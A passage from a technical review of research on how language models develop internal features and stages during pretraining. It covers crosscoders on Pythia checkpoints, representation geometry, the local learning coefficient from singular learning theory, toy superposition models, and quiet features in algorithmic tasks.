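Σₜ |*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ(*x*)|*d*ᵢₜ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where Ω grows with the size of each feature's contribution and λ sets the penalty's weight. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint only adds to the penalty, so training shortens it. Researchers therefore use the length of *d*ᵢₜ, called the decoder norm, as a measure of the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

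Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on plural nouns and 0 on everything else, and the model has only two activations:

| Step | Decoder vector | Decoder norm | Contribution on plural nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1,000 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0) |
| 10,000 | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 100,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The feature is absent at step 500, has 30% of its full strength at step 1,000 and is fully formed by step 10,000. After that its strength stays the same but its direction turns by 53 degrees, so detecting this change with a crosscoder requires checking the decoder's direction as well as its norm.

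To check that the decoder norm is a fair measure of a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained a probe at each checkpoint to detect when each feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm.

### Most features start forming near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from each. They found two main groups of features. The first group existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered at around step 128, and then slowly faded. The second group began to form at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later times, with some features rising abruptly and others gradually.

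Most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 21 (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed in that period and lasted this long survived for nearly the whole run.

The onset near step 1,000 also appeared in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. But in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were there from the start.

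In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which serve the same purpose as induction heads, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that are active throughout a particular kind of text. Induction heads form in a narrow window, but these induction features appeared over more than half of the run. Evidently, one component can change quickly while related features build up slowly.

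More complex features seem to form later, but the tendency is weak. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M. The correlation between these ratings and the features' peak times was 0.31, so rated complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in peak time.

They also report that most features turned almost 90 degrees at around step 1,000, then rotated more slowly for the rest of training. I put less weight on the first turn than on the later rotation.

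The features that formed at this point had almost no strength before it, so their earlier decoder vectors were close to zero and the directions of those vectors may be mostly noise.

To test whether the features matter for behaviour, Ge and colleagues scored each one in Pythia-160M on simple tasks by multiplying activation by slope, as Yao and colleagues did for neurons. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. Three of these later features each had the largest effect at different points in training. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the top features disrupted subject-verb agreement, and keeping only those features was enough to recover it. Random sets of features had far less effect. For indirect object identification, removing the top features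 greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

### The steepest part of the loss curve comes first

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, but most of these features start to form after that. To find out what the model learns early on, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in real text. The predictions quickly came to match both, and at about the same time the loss approached the lowest value a model can reach with these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model first learns these simple statistics and then forms sparse features to lower the loss further.

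However, a crosscoder finds only features that are active on a small share of inputs, and a probe can detect information earlier. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted probes to the last layer of Pythia-6.9B to identify whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. On nouns not used for fitting, the probes were right 60% of the time before pretraining and 93% at step 512. At step 512, the model itself did no better than chance (50%) when choosing between "is" and "are". By step 2,000, both the probes and the model were right every time.

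This lag does not affect every ability. For choosing between "herself" and "himself", the probe's accuracy and the model's own rose together.

### The output layer has its own timetable

A model can fail to use information that a probe can read because its output layer is still learning. This layer, called the unembedding or readout, is the matrix of token vectors that turns the last representation into logits. If *h* is the representation and *w* a token's vector, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

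Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*,

so an answer can improve because the representation changed, because the readout changed, or both.

To track how the readout changes, He and colleagues trained crosscoders on the token vectors themselves at 32 checkpoints. A feature here is a direction that a group of tokens share. In three sizes of Pythia, six measures of change, such as growth and rotation of the decoder vectors, were jointly highest between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The result was less certain for the largest model, where only 222 of 400 random resamples of the features gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B, change peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

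Probes fitted directly to the token vectors, without a dictionary, gave similar timing. He and colleagues tested 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over training, and 33 of the 35 categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

They also combined representations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's step-256 representations by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best readout lowered it by just 0.05.

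A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the readout's timing can vary independently of the final loss. He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 with the lowest rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with the highest. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They trained only one model at each rate, and the readout makes up a much larger share of a model this small than of Pythia-1B.

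Because of these changes, a dictionary from the end of training is of limited use for studying the beginning. A sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M's final readout reconstructed that readout well but failed on early ones. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint worked throughout, but they used 11% to 14% of their features for each token, compared with 1.9% to 3.5% for a crosscoder of the same size. They also had no shared list of features, which is needed to follow a feature over time.

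### New features after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations had shifted, and trained most of their crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. For Pythia-1B, one set of three came from 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to about step 500, about step 2,000 and the end of the run at step 143,000. The first two are on either side of the onset that Ge and colleagues found.

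Accuracy was again above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable. To find out whether the features behind it also stayed the same, Bayazit and colleagues estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb, measured in log-probability, would fall if the feature's activation were zero. A feature's relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of its effect at that checkpoint divided by the sum of the sizes at all three checkpoints. If the effects are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6, the relative effects are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The relative effect ignores sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both.

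The table gives examples from Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
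| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the important features detected particular words or word fragments. Later, more of them detected grammatical categories, and this shift continued after accuracy levelled off. Most of the important features were shared by the last two checkpoints, but many had nearly all their effect at just one of them.

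Something similar happened in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Its accuracy on agreement was about the same at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but the languages shared more of their ten most important features at the later checkpoint. The increase was largest among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

The descriptions of features rely on the researchers' reading of the texts that most activate each feature, but the indirect effects have better support. When Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time from Pythia-1B, the relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint the removal would harm more, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation for the decoder norm was only 0.79, so a feature's strength is a less accurate guide to its importance.

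### When a feature only seems to appear or disappear

The sparsity penalty can make a weak feature look absent. The simplest such penalty, L1, is proportional to the size of each contribution. If a feature's true contribution is *c*, the crosscoder learns the value *u* that minimises (*c* − *u*)² + λ*u*, which is *c* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. In the plural-noun example, the true contributions have sizes 0, 0.6, 2 and 2. With λ = 1, the crosscoder shrinks them to 0, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5, so at step 1,000 the feature seems to have 7% of its full strength instead of 30%, and with λ = 1.2 or more it looks absent at that step.

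Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this problem when they compared the base model Gemma 2 2B with its chat-trained version. They also identified a second problem, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. To detect both, they calculated the scale at which each supposedly chat-only feature best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the scale that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model.

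Most of the 3,176 chat-only features found by an L1 crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues also used a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest contributions in each batch instead of penalising their size, and most of the chat-only features it found passed.

Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can wrongly shrink a feature's decoder to zero at some checkpoints. Some of their checkpoint-specific features may therefore be present at other checkpoints, but weak or represented differently. The relative indirect effect can't rule this out, because it measures how a feature affects a checkpoint's predictions through that checkpoint's decoder, and if the decoder is zero, the measured effect is zero too. Their evidence is stronger for a change in which features matter most than for the complete absence of any one feature.

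Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which distorts strong features less. The penalty still rises steeply for small contributions, so a feature may start to form somewhat before it shows up. Even so, the early burst of change is well supported, because the word-category probes, which don't use a dictionary, show similar changes in the same part of training.

Disappearances are harder to interpret, because the model may keep a concept after its feature vanishes. In their largest dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and vanished sharply, and no two were active at the same time. They then searched for similar features in dictionaries of different sizes. In each dictionary, almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, though larger dictionaries divided the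 period among more features. The model had kept the concept, but the crosscoder represented it with a new entry, perhaps because the inputs that activated it had changed slightly.

This splitting mainly affected features that are active on many inputs. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared models and likewise found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things. Splitting could also explain some of the turn-taking in the agreement task, because two of the three features there detect the end of the same kind of phrase.

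The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can measure how quickly features change. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000. An onset between them takes at most 1% of the run, which is abrupt in raw steps, but it could fill 11.5% of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1. Ge and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with half as many checkpoints, so the onset doesn't seem to result from their choice of checkpoints, but this test can't show what happens between checkpoints. Late in training, their checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that seems to appear suddenly could have formed over a tenth of the run. For Bayazit and colleagues, the gap between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens is almost 99% of training, so their results show that features changed over that period but not how quickly.

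The choice of checkpoints can change how a feature appears to develop during training. In the main readout crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. When He and colleagues trained another crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%.

The share of early-decaying features also depends on the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty, and it ranged from 7% to 46% across settings for Pythia-160M. Changing only the crosscoder's random seed moved it by at most about one percentage point. The timing of the readout's reorganisation was much more stable. It fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia crosscoders.

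Two dictionaries can contain different features even when the totals are stable. Work by Paulo and Belrose, cited by He et al., shows that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features. Evidence for when a particular feature appears is therefore stronger if a second crosscoder, trained with another seed, finds the same feature appearing at the same time.

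## Does a network's overall structure change in stages while its loss falls steadily?

The features a crosscoder identifies depend partly on how researchers train it. Other measures summarise a whole representation, or the region of weights around a solution, in one number, without listing individual features. Some of these numbers rise and fall during training while the loss only falls, and researchers have used the turning points to divide training into stages.

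### Expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 models (1 billion and 7 billion). For each passage, they recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, which determine the model's next prediction. They then calculated how much of the variance in these activations lay along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

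If direction *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the variance, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give a RankMe of 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, RankMe is only 1.18. Li and colleagues also used αReQ. When they ranked the variances from largest to smallest, the *i*th was roughly proportional to *i*^(−α), and αReQ is the exponent α. A higher αReQ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance, so it tends to rise when RankMe falls.

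Both measures changed direction twice during pretraining:

- In a short "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the variance collapsed onto a few directions.
- In an "entropy-seeking" phase, it spread out again and RankMe grew two- to threefold.
- In a "compression-seeking" phase, it became concentrated in the strongest directions and RankMe fell.

The loss fell almost without interruption. The same sequence appeared in both model families and in intermediate layers, although OLMo-2 7B seemed to begin another round of expansion and compression late in training.

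Li and colleagues identify the phases by the shapes of the curves and don't give step numbers for the boundaries. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found the same three phases in Pythia. Billa also trained six small transformers on tasks such as copying and arithmetic, and in all of them RankMe collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, used a different measure, the number of directions along which a document's tokens vary. In Pythia-1.4B this number also dropped, recovered and fell again late in training. They also tracked how each document's representation changes from layer to layer. The pattern of change differs sharply between untrained and trained models, and they place the boundary between the two patterns at steps 256 to 512. That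 interval covers 0.2% of the run, or 5.8% of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest match for the preceding text in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. 72% of its matches were four tokens or shorter. Pythia's agreement with the lookup model grew during the expansion and peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the compression, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these links are mainly correlations.

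Billa makes a stronger claim, that the collapse and recovery of RankMe reliably come before a model learns a hard task. However, the collapse was over by about step 1,000 for every task, and the hard tasks generally took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse would have come first even if it were unrelated to learning them. In Pythia-2.8B, Billa also found a gap of about 49,000 steps between the change in RankMe and success at logical deduction, but the test had only 26 questions.

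### A turning point without a sudden change

A measure can rise and then fall even when the representation changes at a constant rate. Suppose a representation has two directions, and the first direction's share of the variance grows steadily from 0% to 100%. RankMe rises from 1 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls back to 1, which would look like an expansion phase followed by a compression phase.

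Li and colleagues reproduced their phases in a small linear classifier trained by gradient descent, again without a sudden event. The classifier first separated the common classes, and its representation expanded as its predictions for them became more confident. It then had to fit the rare classes into the same few dimensions. Each direction grew at a rate proportional to its current strength, so the strongest grew fastest and RankMe fell. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the representation had enough dimensions for every class. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the representation only expanded. Real language models also have unequal token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary, so the explanation could apply to them, but Li and colleagues haven't extended the theory to transformers.

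Whether training appears to have phases also depends on the measure. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) confirms that RankMe rises and then falls in Pythia. But the share of variance in the strongest direction moves steadily towards its final value, with most of the change in the first 25% of training. IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over all directions, does the same.

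The compression may also affect the model's performance less than it appears to. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy on the science questions rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy dropped to 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. They conclude that the model uses the full range of directions, and that measures of geometry should cover all of them. But RankMe is very sensitive to the strongest directions, so growth in directions that this task hardly needs can lower it a lot.

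### The local learning coefficient

A second way to look for stages starts from the weights. Near a good solution, some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply and others barely affect it. The local learning coefficient, λ, summarises this in one number. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. In the earlier product example, the loss (1 − *ab*)² depends on two weights, but they can move along the curve *ab* = 1 without changing the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that few combinations of its weights need precise values, however many weights it has.

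Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate it. Researchers start at a checkpoint and run gradient descent with random noise added at each step, keeping the weights close to the checkpoint. They then measure how far the loss rises on average, and a larger rise gives a higher estimate. The definition of λ assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training, so estimates for mid-training checkpoints are only approximate.

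### A switch between two solutions

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as it sees more examples. The free energy *F* of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its probability, apart from a constant shared by all regions. For a region around a solution with loss *L*, after *n* examples,

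*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy, which is the sum of two terms. The first measures error and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The second measures complexity and grows much more slowly. The learner can therefore favor a simple but less accurate solution when there are few examples and a more complex, accurate one when there are many.

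Suppose the simpler of two solutions has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a λ that is lower by 5. The extra errors cost it 0.01*n*, while its simplicity saves 5 log *n*. The two are equal at about 4,170 examples. The odds between the solutions are the exponential of the difference in free energy:

| Examples | Cost of extra errors | Saving from simplicity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simpler |
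| 3,900 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 10 to 1 for the simpler |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 4,430 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 10 to 1 for the more complex |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the more complex |

Most of the switch happens within about 530 examples. The two solutions could work in completely different ways, but if the loss is around 3, the switch lowers it by only 0.3%.

If both solutions have the same loss, the simpler one is favoured at every *n*, by a margin that grows as log *n*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this comparison between solutions with similar training losses to analyse grokking.

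### Why gradient descent may behave differently

The switch in the example is a Bayesian transition, which can happen no matter how far apart the two solutions are. Gradient descent can stay near one solution long after another has a lower free energy, because no downhill path connects them. Gradient descent can also move between solutions while the data stay the same, which the formula doesn't describe.

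*Math for AI safety* states that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. It does, however, cite a derivation of stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

Noise is one possible connection. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise, which researchers also use to estimate λ. Among solutions with the same loss, the noise pulls the weights towards those with more freedom to move, and the pull strengthens as the weights get closer. The same effect in ordinary training would favour simple solutions too, but noise from choosing batches of examples has a different form from the added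 noise.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, treated the Bayesian theory as an analogy and tested whether λ could identify stages in ordinary training. They studied two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, with no neurons between them. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each of its inputs was a series of (*x*, *y*) pairs that followed a hidden linear rule plus noise, and it had to predict the next *y*. The rule was different in every series, so the transformer had to work it out from the earlier pairs.

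Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout both runs and placed boundaries between stages where its curve turned or levelled off. They then checked separately how the model's behaviour and internal structure had changed.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens tend to follow which |
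| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Rest of the induction circuit |
| Language 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing specific identified |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
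| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Working out the rule from the earlier pairs |
| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialising in inputs like the training data |
| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialisation |
| Regression 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing specific identified |

Several of these boundaries are hard to see in the loss. In the language model, the loss fell by an average of 2.6 per 1,000 steps in the first stage, then by 0.22, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 in the next four. Any loss curve that flattens gradually would give a similar series, so these averages don't show when the induction circuit formed.

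The third and fourth regression stages are even harder to see in the loss. Together they take up 56% of the run but account for only 4.5% of the total fall in loss. During those stages, λ fell by a third of its earlier increase, and the model changed how it handled unfamiliar inputs.

Not all of these stages are abrupt. The third language stage took 4% of the run, but the fourth regression stage took 39%. Placing some of the boundaries also takes judgement. For example, λ rises during both of the first two language stages, so the boundary between them is a point where the curve flattens, and its position can depend on how much the researchers smooth the noisy estimate of λ.

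The free-energy formula doesn't explain the timing of every stage. In the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages, both the loss and λ fell. If the terms that the short formula leaves out don't matter much, a solution with lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at every number of examples, so a Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the beginning. But the regression model didn't begin the first of its two stages of this kind until step 40,000. The delay probably has more to do with the path that gradient descent takes than with a change in which solution has the lower free energy.

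Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training with other random seeds. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. The researchers call their results suggestive evidence that λ and internal structure are linked. The evidence is only that the two changed at about the same times. The researchers did not intervene on λ to see whether the structure would change in response.

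### A toy model with visible stages

Matching λ to internal structure is easier in a network small enough to draw. The toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, compresses a list of features into fewer hidden activations and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

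When a network has six features and two hidden activations, each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, with almost no length if the network ignores that feature. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues found in 2023 that the arrows tend to settle into regular polygons. In one run, the network passed through two four-arrow forms, which differed in their bias terms, and then grew a fifth arrow to make a pentagon. The loss stayed nearly flat while the network held each form. When the network moved to the next form, the loss dropped and the estimate of λ rose.

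They also used the toy model to check the Bayesian theory. A pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The theory predicts that the hexagon should become more probable than the pentagon at 601 examples, and when they sampled from the Bayesian probabilities directly, the switch came at about 600. This prediction includes a constant term for each shape. Without those constants, the short formula gives about 445 examples. The 4,170 in the earlier example would also change if the two solutions had different constants.

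Training moved between the forms in the same direction as the Bayesian switch, towards lower loss and higher λ. This fits the idea that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but it doesn't show that the counterpart determines when the transition happens.

The steps blend together in larger versions of the toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained versions of different widths (numbers of hidden activations) on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow models, each feature had either a substantial arrow or almost none. As the width increased, the share of features with an arrow rose continuously until it reached 100%. The loss fell slowly up to that critical width, then roughly in inverse proportion to width.

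Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition. This transition occurs across finished models of different widths, so it isn't a stage of training. But it is another case where many nearly all-or-nothing changes add up to a smooth total. If some features are more common than others, the network represents the most common ones first. Guo and colleagues also derived that the critical width grows roughly as *E* log(*N*/*E*), where *N* is the number of features in the data and *E* is the average number active at once, so going from 50 to 100 active features would make the critical width about 1.7 times as large.

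*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds that the loss also falls smoothly during training in a related toy model when features have to share dimensions. It falls as a power of training time, with an exponent of about 1. Again, the smooth loss doesn't show whether the individual features formed gradually.

### When the coefficient changes for other reasons

To reveal stages in models too large to draw, λ should change when structure forms and stay fairly constant otherwise. In 2026, a researcher tested this in the toy model of superposition and published the results online. The researcher looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weights from about 1.81 to 2.00, which marks the point where the network fully uses both hidden dimensions.

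Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those that did, λ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features had appeared much earlier, around step 700, so the high λ reflected their later rearrangement rather than their first appearance.

The researcher then made the inputs less sparse, so that the network kept just two features and no jump could occur. The estimate of λ still drifted about three times as far over training as it had under the original settings. A large change in λ over training is therefore not evidence that a circuit has formed.

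This is a weaker objection to Hoogland and colleagues' method, which looks for turning points in λ rather than its total change and checks them against other measurements. The researcher also concluded that λ is useful as confirmation alongside other measures. But the result makes it risky to rely on λ alone in a large model, where nobody knows in advance which structures to look for.

Billa's results support the same conclusion. In the smallest of the six transformers, with 405,000 parameters, λ changed at the same time as performance, with no distinct signal beforehand. So λ may track a change correctly without giving any warning of it.

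### A representation that improves smoothly

The clearest evidence against stages comes from *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) by Farrugia-Roberts, one of Hoogland's co-authors. Farrugia-Roberts trained small transformers, with 142,000 parameters each, on sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by a hidden process with three states. An ideal predictor would use the letters so far to work out the probability of each state, then use those probabilities to predict the next letter. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each set of them is a point in a triangle, or simplex.

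Earlier work had found that transformers trained on this task represent the probabilities in their last layer, where a linear probe can recover them. Farrugia-Roberts fitted a new probe at each measurement and compared the probe's error with the transformer's excess loss, which is how much worse the transformer's predictions are than the ideal predictor's. The measurements covered 16 random seeds and 10 million steps, with one at every step for the first 1,000 steps and then about 100 for each tenfold increase in the number of steps.

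Both errors fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, though the probe's error did so only after a short initial period. As training went on, the points the probe recovered formed an increasingly sharp copy of the ideal predictor's pattern. The internal representation and the output improved together, with no sign of separate stages. The measurements were closely spaced, so they are unlikely to have missed a long plateau or a large jump.

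In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, began to rise at around 50 million steps, and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests a simpler explanation than a new stage. A finite transformer can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, so its representation may be approaching a nearby point instead.

Suppose the representation is a single number that moves from 0 towards 1, and the ideal value is 0.9. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0 as the number reaches 0.9, then rises and levels off at 0.01, even though the number moves in the same direction the whole time. In more dimensions, the representation can pass near the ideal without hitting it, so the error dips without reaching zero. This model predicted the levelling-off before it appeared, but when Farrugia-Roberts fitted a simple version to the measurements, the fit wasn't close.

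Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation between the two errors, and hasn't shown that the better representation causes the better predictions. The task also has a single underlying structure, whereas a language model learns many skills that vary greatly in how common they are. Each measurement used a newly fitted probe, so the directions that carry the information could have rotated without being detected.

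## Can features grow gradually while outputs stay flat or jump?

In Farrugia-Roberts's transformers, the representation and the predictions improved together. In other networks, internal measures improve for a long time while an output curve stays flat, and then the output improves suddenly. This often happens because some outputs need several parts at once, so each part can grow with little visible effect until the others are in place.

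### An output that needs three parts

Suppose an output is the product of three features' strengths, each between 0 and 1. If all three grow from 0 to 1 at the same steady rate, the output rises from 0 to 0.125 in the first half of the run and from 0.729 to 1 in the last tenth. If one feature is missing, the output is zero however strong the other two are.

Adding binary numbers works in much the same way. Each digit of the sum depends on the two digits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, so misreading just one of them flips the answer. Suppose a network reads each bit correctly with probability (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading. If its errors are independent, it gets the sum digit right with probability (1 + *r*³)/2. The loss in the table assumes that the network's confidence matches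 this probability.

| *r* | Each bit read correctly | *r*³ | Sum digit correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.125 | 56% | 0.685 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.729 | 86% | 0.397 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

When the network is halfway to reading every bit perfectly, its loss has fallen by only 1%.

However, the parts don't necessarily grow at a steady rate, because they speed each other up, as the two weights did in the earlier example. If three equal factors start at 0.1 and the loss is half the squared difference between their product and 1, gradient flow takes 8.1 units of time to bring them to 0.5 and only 1.4 more to bring them to 0.9. The factors speed up, though less than their product does. Multiplying the parts therefore explains why the output lags behind them, but only measurements can show how gradually the parts grow.

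Induction heads are a real example of a circuit with several parts. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations, starting with attention to the previous token. It groups these into three subcircuits and attributes the sudden formation of induction heads to how the subcircuits interact.

### Quiet features

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for internal features in transformers trained on ten tasks. Three tasks used binary numbers and were addition, multiplication and finding the majority among several majorities. Five used graphs and were breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, topological sorting and minimum spanning trees. The other two were finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum and choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible. They trained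 18,544 models and recorded the lowest loss at each compute budget.

In six tasks, this loss had a clear slow phase followed by a fast one. In four of them, including addition, it stayed roughly constant, then fell suddenly to near zero. In the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search, it fell gradually, then steeply. Single training runs had similar phases. Averaging over many skills could hide such drops in a language model's overall loss.

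Naidu and colleagues then fitted linear probes for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would calculate, such as the carries when adding numbers or the queue of points to explore next in breadth-first search. Before the task loss began to fall, probes for several of these values already did better than probes on untrained models. They call these early features "quiet features". Other features appeared only during or after the drop in loss.

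Researchers tested whether trained models needed the quiet features by moving the activations along a probe's direction until the probe gave both answers a probability of 50%. The table compares the effect on accuracy with the effect of removing a random direction.

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
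| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Digit of first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Digit of first number | −0.05 |
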